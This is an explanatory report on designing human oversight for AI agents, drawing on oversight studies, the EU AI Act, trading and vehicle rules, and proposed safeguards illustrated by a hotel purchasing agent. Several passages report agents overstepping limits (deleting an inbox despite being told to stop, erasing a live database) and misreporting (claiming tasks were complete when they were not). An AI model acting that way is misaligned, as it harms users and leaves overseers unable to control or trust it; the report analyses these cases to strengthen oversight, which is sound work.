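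Yan's study is the closest thing to a trial of the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, and it points to a practical difficulty. People can set limits in advance only if they are willing to decide before seeing the case. But Yan's participants had four broad categories and an 11-minute session, while a firm's lawyers and managers could spend weeks writing much more detailed rules.

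Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, the study counts approving an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy as a failure, though some people might want the insurance. Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, even though their results differed.

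The three experiments in the table differ in so many ways that their ranking means little. But people did worst when a whole session contained only one bad request, which is the setup closest to normal working conditions.

| Who checked | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | A clearly dangerous command | One request in a session | 14% |
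| 36 programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | An error that automatic checks missed | One task in three | 39% |
| 35 people with their own rules (Yan) | An action beyond the request | Seven actions in 18 | 40% |
| 34 people deciding every action (Yan) | The same | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

The retailer's recruiter faces a different problem, because the recommendations may each look sensible but contain a bias that shows only across many applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this problem by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

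The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw twelve pairs of these people and chose one of each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

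Participants followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, just as readily as the fair one. Participants without AI slightly favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also moved choices against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues reject automation bias as the explanation. Participants often ignored the advice of both systems. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They gave the advice too little weight to benefit from its accuracy, but its bias still affected who got the job.

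The experiment also casts doubt on warnings as a way to meet Article 14's provision on automation bias. Its participants received a more specific warning than most overseers will get, and it was clearly not enough. The experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, because no group used the generic system without one.

Pay may explain part of the result. The generic system was more accurate, so participants who ignored its bias could expect to earn more. Real recruiters risk discrimination claims, which should make them more cautious. But in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the system. The retailer could provide that guidance by, for example, telling its overseer to reconsider any case where the agent marked someone down for a gap in employment.

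The participants also had an easier task than the overseer of an agent. They saw one pair at a time, with the reasons for each grade. An agent might already have written to one of the applicants before anyone reviewed its grades.

### What improved people's results

People did better once they learned about their own mistakes. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors they corrected rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement.

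Participants also seemed to catch hidden errors more often after a recent visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task whose check had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison, and the tasks differed, so the true effect may be smaller. The result still suggests that a firm should not rely on a single training course. The test mode with planted errors that AESIA recommends would probably help more if overseers used it regularly.

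An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they had received an explanation of it and worked with it over several rounds. The piece also gives examples of successful oversight, in which operators intervened when a self-driving car was getting into danger and child welfare specialists corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. In both examples, people had their own information to compare with the system's output, such as a view of the road or experience with similar families.

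*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research in which people and agents working together got better results than agents alone, although communication problems added steps in a simulated version. This research does not show that a person who only watches an agent would prevent harm.

The developers' habit of agreeing on a plan first also looks promising, given how often Claude Code's users reject plans. A plan takes only a few minutes to read, and the user sees it before the agent acts. But the agent may not keep to the plan, so a person or a program still has to compare it with the record of what the agent did.

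### How long it took to notice real incidents

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The case shows that people affected by AI agents can learn what the agents did before the company running them does, even if that company has full access to the agents. OpenAI was a developer testing its own agents, so the case doesn't show how well a deployer's overseer would perform.

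Noticing a problem quickly is sometimes not enough to stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. She noticed and told it to stop, but it carried on. She was acting as an ordinary user, and her instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow. An approval gate outside the agent would not have depended on the agent following instructions.

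In a third case, which involved a business customer, a coding agent made by Replit erased a live database in 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues list this among large production incidents. A deleted database tends to be obvious because other software stops working, but the gradual harms described earlier, such as unfair refusals of housing benefit, produce no such signal.

Firms rarely publish cases in which an agent was stopped in time. Anthropic describes three from its own offices, and an automatic check intervened in all three. In one, Claude had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic selected these examples to promote the check, so they do not indicate how often it fails.

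### From Ben Green's survey to the AI Act

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and submit that evidence to public review before using an algorithm.

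In a policy brief, Walter (2023) applied a similar standard to the draft AI Act. He wrote that firms should use human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in that particular case, and that the Act did not consider human error in supervision. The second claim was too strong, since Article 14 mentions automation bias.

The Commission's own researchers have since concluded from the experiment with recruiters and lenders that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that firms stop relying on individual overseers and build a wider system around them, including checks on what happens to applicants over time and on the cases in which people overrule the AI. These checks would also suit AI agents, because they examine results over many cases.

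The demand for proof could also lead to less oversight, although Green wanted more caution about using the algorithm at all. A firm that finds its overseers catch very little may decide to run the system without them. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way, although it replaced the approvals with an automatic check and kept people available for cases the check could not resolve. The AI Act forbids removing the overseer of a high-risk system altogether, but a firm whose agent issues refunds could cite the same evidence as a reason to have no one in charge.

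Firms would also need larger tests than they might expect. The retailer's trial run had five planted errors among forty invented applications. An overseer who catches 60% of errors on average would still find two or fewer of the five about a third of the time, by chance. The retailer would get a more reliable figure by repeating the test every few weeks with new errors and combining the results.

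## Oversight designs already accepted in finance and transport

Long before companies had AI agents, trading firms and carmakers were using machines too fast for a person to check. Regulators in both fields have set binding rules for what the machine must do by itself and what a person must do, and some of these rules include time limits in seconds.

### Trading algorithms in the European Union

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. Firms that trade this way in the EU must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*.

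Before a trading firm sends an order, its software must check it against limits on price, value and volume that the firm has set in advance. The software blocks any order outside those limits, whether or not anyone at the firm has noticed it. It must also cap the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange.

The firm must also count how often a trading strategy repeats. After a set number of executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Unlike an ordinary stop button, this control halts the system without anyone having to act.

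If a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, it may do so only for that trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. Staff therefore approve a few exceptions and leave the rest to the software.

While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must someone from risk management or an independent control function who does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. According to the recitals of the companion regulation for exchanges, on EUR-Lex, an alert must be almost instant to be effective. The five-second limit applies only to the software, but the people who receive the alert must act as soon as possible, if necessary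 by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm that halts a program after it has bought shares but before it has sold them still owns the shares and can lose money on them. The firm must therefore also track its exposure continuously and be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

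Firms have more time to detect market manipulation, which may become visible only in a pattern of orders. Their surveillance software must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. Firms must review every year whether the software still minimises false alarms and missed cases.

### Blocks that a trader cannot override

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how it interprets these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing draws on a review of firms' pre-trade controls that followed a sudden crash on Nordic markets in 2022.

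ESMA treats trading as algorithmic when a program determines an order's price or size, even if a trader authorises each order. Adding human approval therefore does not free a firm from its algorithmic trading duties. Under the GDPR and California's privacy regulations, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automation.

ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold but let them proceed. A trader may not override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader should have to take an active step before proceeding, such as re-entering the order's details. This would make it harder to dismiss warnings out of habit, as many users of coding agents seem to do.

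Trading programs often split one large order into many small ones. Firms must limit the total as well as each part, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot keep buying. ESMA does not accept the head of a trading desk as an independent monitor of that desk's traders, or the IT department as having the power to challenge them. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

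### The US rule and Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the equivalent US rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

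According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), manual pre-trade checks are enough if a broker on the exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the pre-trade checks must be automatic.

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when a single fault caused the broker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

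Knight used a program called a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

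On 1 August a signal meant for the new code activated the old function. The server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Staff could have noticed the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts or made anyone responsible for acting on them, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

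When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building on the firm's risk monitoring screen. The screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders.

The two positions together grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have cut off the orders in about a second. If an alert had gone out after five seconds, the positions would already have been roughly $12 million. If someone had then taken a minute to decide, they would have reached about $160 million. The true pace must have varied, but a person pressing a stop button could not have kept the firm anywhere near its limit.

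Knight Capital's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading instead of pressing a stop button. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the SEC concluded that it needed one.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 losses, which was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC (2013)).

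### What financial regulators have written about AI agents

AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, as ESMA notes. The Act therefore does not require an overseer for it, but the trading rules still apply. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, since these signals often lead to orders without human intervention. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing covers AI in general, not agents specifically.

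Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists "trade execution agents" among the types of AI agent that members of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, are beginning to explore. These agents analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them.

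FINRA leaves the answers to the firms. Ruppert says that his post creates no new requirements, and FINRA's chief information officer told a conference that AI does not change firms' supervisory duties (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, issued more specific guidance in October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final guidance asks financial firms to define when an agent must seek human approval, based on the risk of each use. The Board also dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, which a bank could miss if it supervised an agent like a new clerk.

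Ordinary investors can already use trading agents, and some platforms offer simple versions of the limits that firms must have. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that Coinbase lets customers confine an agent to a separate account and cap its capital and trade size. It also describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip in February 2026 but instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 according to the agent. A cap on transfer size would have blocked the payment even if nobody had foreseen the cause of the mistake.

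### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads. The speed limit for this was first 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. To the extent national traffic law allows, the driver does not have to steer or watch the road. She must stay belted in her seat, and the car checks that she is available, for example by tracking her eyes or her use of the controls.

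When the car approaches a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks, it asks her to take over. It switches off any film on its built-in screen and makes its warnings more urgent if she does not react. The car keeps driving in the meantime, but if she still has not taken over, it brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

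A car travels about 170 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h, and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The rule works only because the system can still drive safely over that distance. Ten seconds would be far too long in a sudden emergency, so if another car swerves into the lane, the system must brake or otherwise react by itself.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it from outside and approve certain manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously and does not steer it.

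Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a driverless shuttle bus, and the bus can pass it only by crossing a solid line. The bus must first enter a "minimal risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends her the data she needs to judge it. If she approves, the bus drives round the lorry. The bus must refuse any manoeuvre she specifies that would endanger people, and must stop if it loses its radio connection.

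The law sets no time limit in seconds for the supervisor's response. The bus must alert her early enough for her to respond, and it is already stationary while she decides. An implementing regulation requires supervisors to have an engineering or similar technical qualification, which is far more specific than the AI Act's requirement of "necessary competence".

### The common pattern

| Rules | What the machine does alone | What a person does | Time allowed |
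|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading | Blocks orders outside the limits and switches off after repeated executions | Responds to alerts, authorises exceptions and turns the system back on | Five seconds for the alert, no fixed time for the response |
| US market access | Rejects orders over the thresholds and likely duplicates | Sets the limits and reviews them every year | Software rejects the order before it reaches the market |
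| UN Regulation 157 | Drives, brakes in an emergency and stops if the driver does not respond | Takes over on request | At least ten seconds before the car starts to stop, except after a severe fault |
| German driverless vehicles | Drives, and stops when it cannot continue lawfully | Approves a manoeuvre or deactivates the vehicle | No fixed time |

In each case, software enforces limits that people set beforehand, and the limits work even if nobody notices a problem. If a car's driver or remote supervisor does not respond, the vehicle stops or remains stationary. A trading system that has switched itself off stays off. People have a narrow task, such as taking the wheel or deciding about one blocked order, and a signal alerts them when they need to do it.

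Most of these designs are consistent with research showing that people are poor at watching for rare faults. The EU trading rules require continuous human monitoring, but only in addition to automatic limits. Knight Capital had human monitoring but lacked automatic limits.

Neither rule guarantees that the person will make a good decision. A driver who has been watching a film may take the wheel within ten seconds and still misjudge the traffic. The shuttle bus supervisor has more time but knows only what the vehicle sends her.

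### Limits that software can count

Firms can copy some of the trading rules directly. The online shop in the earlier calculations could use software that switches off a refund agent after 50 refunds in an hour and keeps it off until a named manager turns it on again. Deleted records, messages sent and money spent are just as easy to count. As with brokers, the limits should be in software that the agent cannot change.

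Other harms do not show up in a count. Suppose the benefits office from an earlier example had limited its agent to twice the usual 40 refusals a night. If the fault had led the agent to refuse 40 people who qualified and accept 40 who did not, the number of refusals would have been normal and the limit would not have stopped the agent.

Trading software can reject an order to buy at twice the current price as an obvious error, because the market supplies a price for comparison. Decisions about job applicants or benefits claims have no such reference figure, so software cannot check them this way.

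Even in trading, checking each order separately can miss the harm. Knight had a control that stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, and it would not have stopped orders close to the market price anyway. The orders were unusual in their total, which is why the rules also require limits on the total.

The rules on market manipulation are probably a better model than the five-second alert for catching unfair patterns in an agent's decisions. Every morning, a retailer could compare its recruitment agent's rejections with those its own recruiters made in earlier years, and investigate if the agent rejected any group noticeably more often. It could hold each day's rejection letters until the next morning's comparison. Any bias the recruiters had would distort the comparison, and a small retailer might have too few applicants for it to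 reveal much.

### When stopping is safe

A stopped car usually does little further harm, but how it stops can matter. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over was its automatic fallback, which was wrong here because the software had misjudged the collision.

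An agent can often pause more safely than a car travelling at 130 km/h. A recruitment agent, for example, can hold a letter overnight with almost no harm. Its overseer then does not have to decide in ten seconds, which would hardly ever be enough time. A driver knows how to drive and can see the road, but an overseer may have to work through twenty steps she has never seen. Programmers who found the hidden errors in a coding agent's work took almost 11 minutes per task on average.

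Pausing the agent achieves much less after it has acted. The trading rules have the same weakness, since the kill function cancels only unfilled orders. If a firm delays its agent's payments and messages, as the shop could do with refunds, it can still cancel them before they go out, as a trading firm can with unfilled orders.

The car rules also assume that the car can recognise situations it cannot handle. It has to detect roadworks ahead before it can ask for help, and regulators approve it only for certain roads and speeds. An agent that misreads "Saturdays after ten" does not detect a problem, so it does not escalate the case. General-purpose agents also have no approved operating area. The firm has to create one by restricting the agent's tools, for example by giving the recruitment agent access to applications for the new branch but not to the files of current staff.

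The trading limits depend less on the machine's judgement, because separate software counts the orders. Trading firms' other safeguards cost more. In the EU, they must test an algorithm before using it and after every material change, and must pay someone independent of the trader to monitor it. A retailer that followed the same rule on independence could not leave oversight of its AI recruitment agent to the branch managers who want their posts filled, or to the IT department that installed it. A chain with a large personnel department could find someone suitable, but a shop with eight employees would probably have to hire an outsider.

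## Oversight designs proposed for AI agents

No regulator has yet set rules for AI agents in general that are as precise as those for trading programs and self-driving cars, but officials, researchers and software companies have proposed designs that firms can choose from. A firm can have a person approve certain actions in advance, or it can limit what the agent can do. It can use software to monitor the agent and alert a person when something looks unusual. Staff can review a sample of the finished work. The firm can also keep a record of each agent and name someone responsible for it.

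Suppose a chain of 40 hotels uses an agent to buy towels, food, cleaning products and small repairs. The agent collects offers, places orders, checks invoices against the orders and triggers payments. Suppose also that it places 400 orders worth €298,000 in total on a typical day, and that a person needs about ten minutes to check one properly.

| Size of order | Orders a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|
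| Under €1,000 | 360 | €90,000 |
| €1,000 to €10,000 | 36 | €108,000 |
| Over €10,000 | 4 | €100,000 |

### Binding rules and advice

The AI Act does not require the hotel chain to appoint an overseer for this agent, because Annex III does not list buying supplies. It would require one if the agent assessed the creditworthiness of self-employed tradespeople, a point Nannini and colleagues make about finance agents.

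Even for a high-risk agent, the Act will make few of these designs compulsory. Singapore's guidance touches on all of them but binds nobody.

| Design | EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Singapore's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Required only for biometric matches, by two people | At high-stakes or irreversible steps |
| Limits set beforehand | Whatever the instructions for use require | On tools, data and outside systems |
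| Monitoring during use | On the basis of the instructions for use | Continuous after launch |
| Review afterwards | No fixed sample or interval | Possible audits of the agent's actions, and regular audits of human oversight |
| Record and responsible person | Logs for at least six months, and a competent overseer | Identity management for agents, and clear responsibilities |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. IMDA updated it to version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA wants people to remain accountable for what agents do, but it accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

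On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific advisers and ethics group jointly recommended, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, that lower-risk uses of AI may move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Any one of these three conditions is enough. The hotel chain's agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, but it makes payments that are hard to recover, so the advisers would want stronger oversight of it than the Act requires.

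The statement is advice to the Commission and creates no duties. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an educational nonprofit, objects that such a statement can leave open whether it is meant to protect the agency of the overseer or of the person affected by the system. For example, a baker whose offers the agent keeps rejecting gains nothing if a buyer at head office could overrule it but doesn't.

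### Approval gates

IMDA recommends approval gates at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and describes four levels of human involvement:

- The person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over or pause the work at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
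- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises its customers to sort an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone. It performs medium-risk actions without waiting but notifies the operator, and it asks before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. The hotel chain could treat a €4,000 towel order as medium-risk, so the agent would place it and notify the buyer, who could still call the supplier that afternoon to cancel.

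Requiring human approval for orders over €10,000 would take 40 minutes of staff time a day and cover a third of the chain's spending. Lowering the threshold to €1,000 would cover 70%, but checking 40 orders a day would take six hours and 40 minutes. To cover the rest, buyers would have to check another 360 small orders a day, which would take 60 hours.

The agent can stay below a threshold without anyone intending it. If two hotels need carpets, it might place two €6,000 orders instead of one €12,000 order, and nobody would see either. The software should therefore add up orders to the same supplier over a week or so before applying the threshold.

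Approval gates also fail when nobody is available to answer. AWS warns against approval workflows with no time limit or fallback, because the agent can stall indefinitely. The hotel chain could pass an unanswered request to a deputy after an hour and cancel it after four. Cancelling a food order would leave a hotel without breakfast, so food requests would need another fallback, such as a standing contract with a regular supplier.

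The greatest risk is that people approve by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and the May version of its framework adds monitoring of how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Neither figure is enough, since a month without a rejection may only mean that the agent made no mistakes, and a response time of an hour may only mean that the buyer was away. Planting a few faulty orders, as AESIA suggests for training, would give clearer evidence of whether people check the agent's work.

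The May version also covers the loss of "tradecraft", the skills people stop practising when an agent does their work, and its effect on business continuity. Buyers who only approve orders may in time forget what carpet ought to cost. They would then approve worse orders and be unable to take over if the agent broke down. The chain could have its buyers handle some purchases themselves from start to finish.

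### Limits set beforehand

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a detailed procedure but has access to the company's bank account can do much more harm than an agent with complete freedom to plan in a closed test environment.

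A firm can narrow an agent's action-space by restricting which systems it can reach and by giving it read-only access to some data. Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent in a supplier's name and asks it to use a new bank account. If the agent can edit the supplier register, the next payment may go to the fraudster. Read-only access to the register prevents this loss even if nobody notices the fraud, because the agent cannot change the account number. A clerk would make any such change after telephoning the supplier.

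Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. IMDA points out that this greatly increases what they can access and do. The hotel chain would find it easier to limit an agent that has separate tools for searching, ordering and paying than one that can open any program on a buyer's computer.

Limits on an agent belong in separate software that the agent cannot change, as they do for brokers. Nannini and colleagues likewise want controls on an agent's privileges to be outside the generative model.

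MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's launch announcement, mentions restricting agents to approved services. The hotel chain could also set limits on spending, speed and scope:

- €450,000 a day in total, about one and a half times normal spending;
- 60 orders an hour;
- suppliers on the register only, with delivery only to its own hotels;
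- three orders a week for the same item to the same hotel.

The limit on repeated orders is the most useful of these against an agent stuck in a loop. If the agent kept repeating an average order of €745 for one hotel, the daily cap would let it spend almost €450,000, but the limit on repeats would stop it at €2,235. A broad cap has to be high enough for a busy day, so a faulty agent can also spend up to that amount.

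Limits take little work to run, but someone has to write them and keep them up to date. They also block some purchases that the firm would want. If a pipe bursts at night and the only available plumber is not on the register, the agent cannot hire him. Either the night manager would need the power to do so, or the agent would need a small emergency allowance.

A limit does not reveal bad purchases that stay within it, such as thin towels at the normal price, or whether the firm set it sensibly. In the discussion below *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara argued that nobody can check a firm's reasons for granting a permission without a record of how the agent used it, and called relying on those reasons alone "governance-by-affidavit". He and Wehrung eventually accepted that firms need both the reasons and the record.

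IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously as they start work. The chain could begin with cleaning products in two hotels and raise the limits after a few hundred orders. IMDA also wants firms to manage changes carefully, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

### Monitors that call a person

Baum and colleagues write that a monitor could refer an action to a person because of uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, or a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour. The hotel chain's monitor might refer an invoice that matches two different orders, a first purchase from a new supplier, or a steady rise in one supplier's share of the business.

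Sirkkavaara's proposal gives the firm some control over how many cases a monitor refers. He suggests several statistical methods, including conformal prediction. At the hotel chain, the monitor could predict the price of each order, and the chain could compare these predictions with the actual prices of past orders that turned out to be sound. If 98% of towel prices fell within 6% of the prediction, and 98% of repair prices within 45%, the monitor would refer any order outside those margins. It would refer towels that cost 10% more than expected but let through a repair that cost 10% more, since repair prices vary much more.

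By choosing 98%, the chain has accepted that about 2% of sound orders will be referred. That is eight a day, or 80 minutes of work at ten minutes each. At 90%, there would be about 40 a day. Being able to choose this rate partly answers Wehrung's worry about permanent suspicion, but the 2% holds only while new orders resemble the old ones. A jump in energy costs could push hundreds of sound orders outside the margins in one week.

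For this reason Sirkkavaara wants monitors to adjust as results accumulate. But a monitor that learns from the latest prices can also learn to treat a problem as normal. If a supplier raises its price by 1% a month, each order looks normal compared with the last, but after two years the hotels pay 27% more. A separate comparison with prices a year earlier would catch this.

A monitor also detects only problems in what it measures. One that checks only prices would let through 500 correctly priced towels that no hotel had asked for.

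### Reviewing a sample afterwards

For ordinary orders, the chain can let the agent act and have a buyer check some of them later. IMDA's level without approvals allows for such audits, and Baum and colleagues treat the inspection of finished runs as a main part of oversight. A sample costs far less than full review, but its use depends on how common the errors are:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − share of orders with an error)^(number of orders checked)

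Suppose 1% of orders contain an error and a buyer checks 20 at random each day, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. Her chance of finding at least one error is 18% on any one day and 95% after 15 days and 300 checks, but by then the agent has placed about 60 faulty orders. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognised only 39%, the share of hidden errors that programmers corrected in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, her chance after 15 days would be 69%.

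Sampling therefore suits frequent, small errors that the firm can correct. It is a poor way to catch a single disastrous order, because a sample of 20 in 400 has only a 5% chance of including it. The chain can improve the odds by checking a larger share of riskier orders, such as those to new suppliers.

The reviewer should check each order against what happened in the hotel rather than rely on the agent's account. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a live test of deployed agents in which agents reported that a task was complete when the underlying system showed it was not. A buyer who wants to know whether 200 towels arrived should ask the housekeeper or look at the delivery record.

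Some problems are visible only across many decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already full, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The purchasing agent could similarly disadvantage small bakeries that take a day to answer when a wholesaler answers in seconds. In its summary of the Singapore framework, the software company LatticeFlow AI lists unfair selection of suppliers as a risk. To find it, the reviewer needs totals for each type of supplier as well as a sample of orders.

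### A record and a named owner

If the purchasing agent shares a login with six buyers, the log shows only that "purchasing" placed an order, not which person or agent did. IMDA recommends managing each agent's identity and access so that its actions are traceable and controllable. If the agent has its own identity, the organisation can revoke its access in a minute without interrupting the buyers. LatticeFlow AI's summary also includes logs that attribute every action to an agent's identity and prevent anyone from deleting a problematic sequence.

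The firm also needs a list of its agents and what they can access. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A deployer could keep the same inventory. The entry for the purchasing agent would include the bank's payment service, the supplier register, the hotels' delivery addresses, and the suppliers and staff whose data it handles.

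IMDA also asks organisations to define who is responsible for what, since several departments and outside vendors may each handle part of an agent. According to Mondaq, this means dividing responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and covering security, performance and data protection in supplier contracts. Naming one owner is the simplest way to ensure that someone looks after the whole agent. For the hotels, the owner might be the head of purchasing, who would approve changes to the limits, answer suppliers' complaints and decide when to retire the agent.

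The agent's owner does not have to be the person who oversees its daily work, and the AI Act does not use the concept of an owner.

A register of agents is cheap but prevents almost nothing by itself. Such registers often go out of date. The head of purchasing may leave, a hotel manager may set up another agent without telling anyone, or the supplier may add a function that nobody records. The hotel chain could make each agent's access expire every six months unless its owner renews it, so that forgotten agents stop working.

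### Anticipatory oversight in practice

Anticipatory oversight, in Baum and colleagues' account, combines several of these designs. The rules that a person sets before a run, and revises after inspecting it, form an agenda. They expect an agenda to contain four kinds of content, which for the hotels might look like this:

| Content | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes, and which takes priority | Keep the hotels supplied at a reasonable price, but put guests' safety before price |
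| What the agent may and may not do | Buy from registered suppliers only and never change bank details |
| Considerations for cases the rules do not settle | Treat small suppliers fairly and avoid cancelling at short notice |
| Conditions for calling a person | A new supplier, an unusual price or a product recall |

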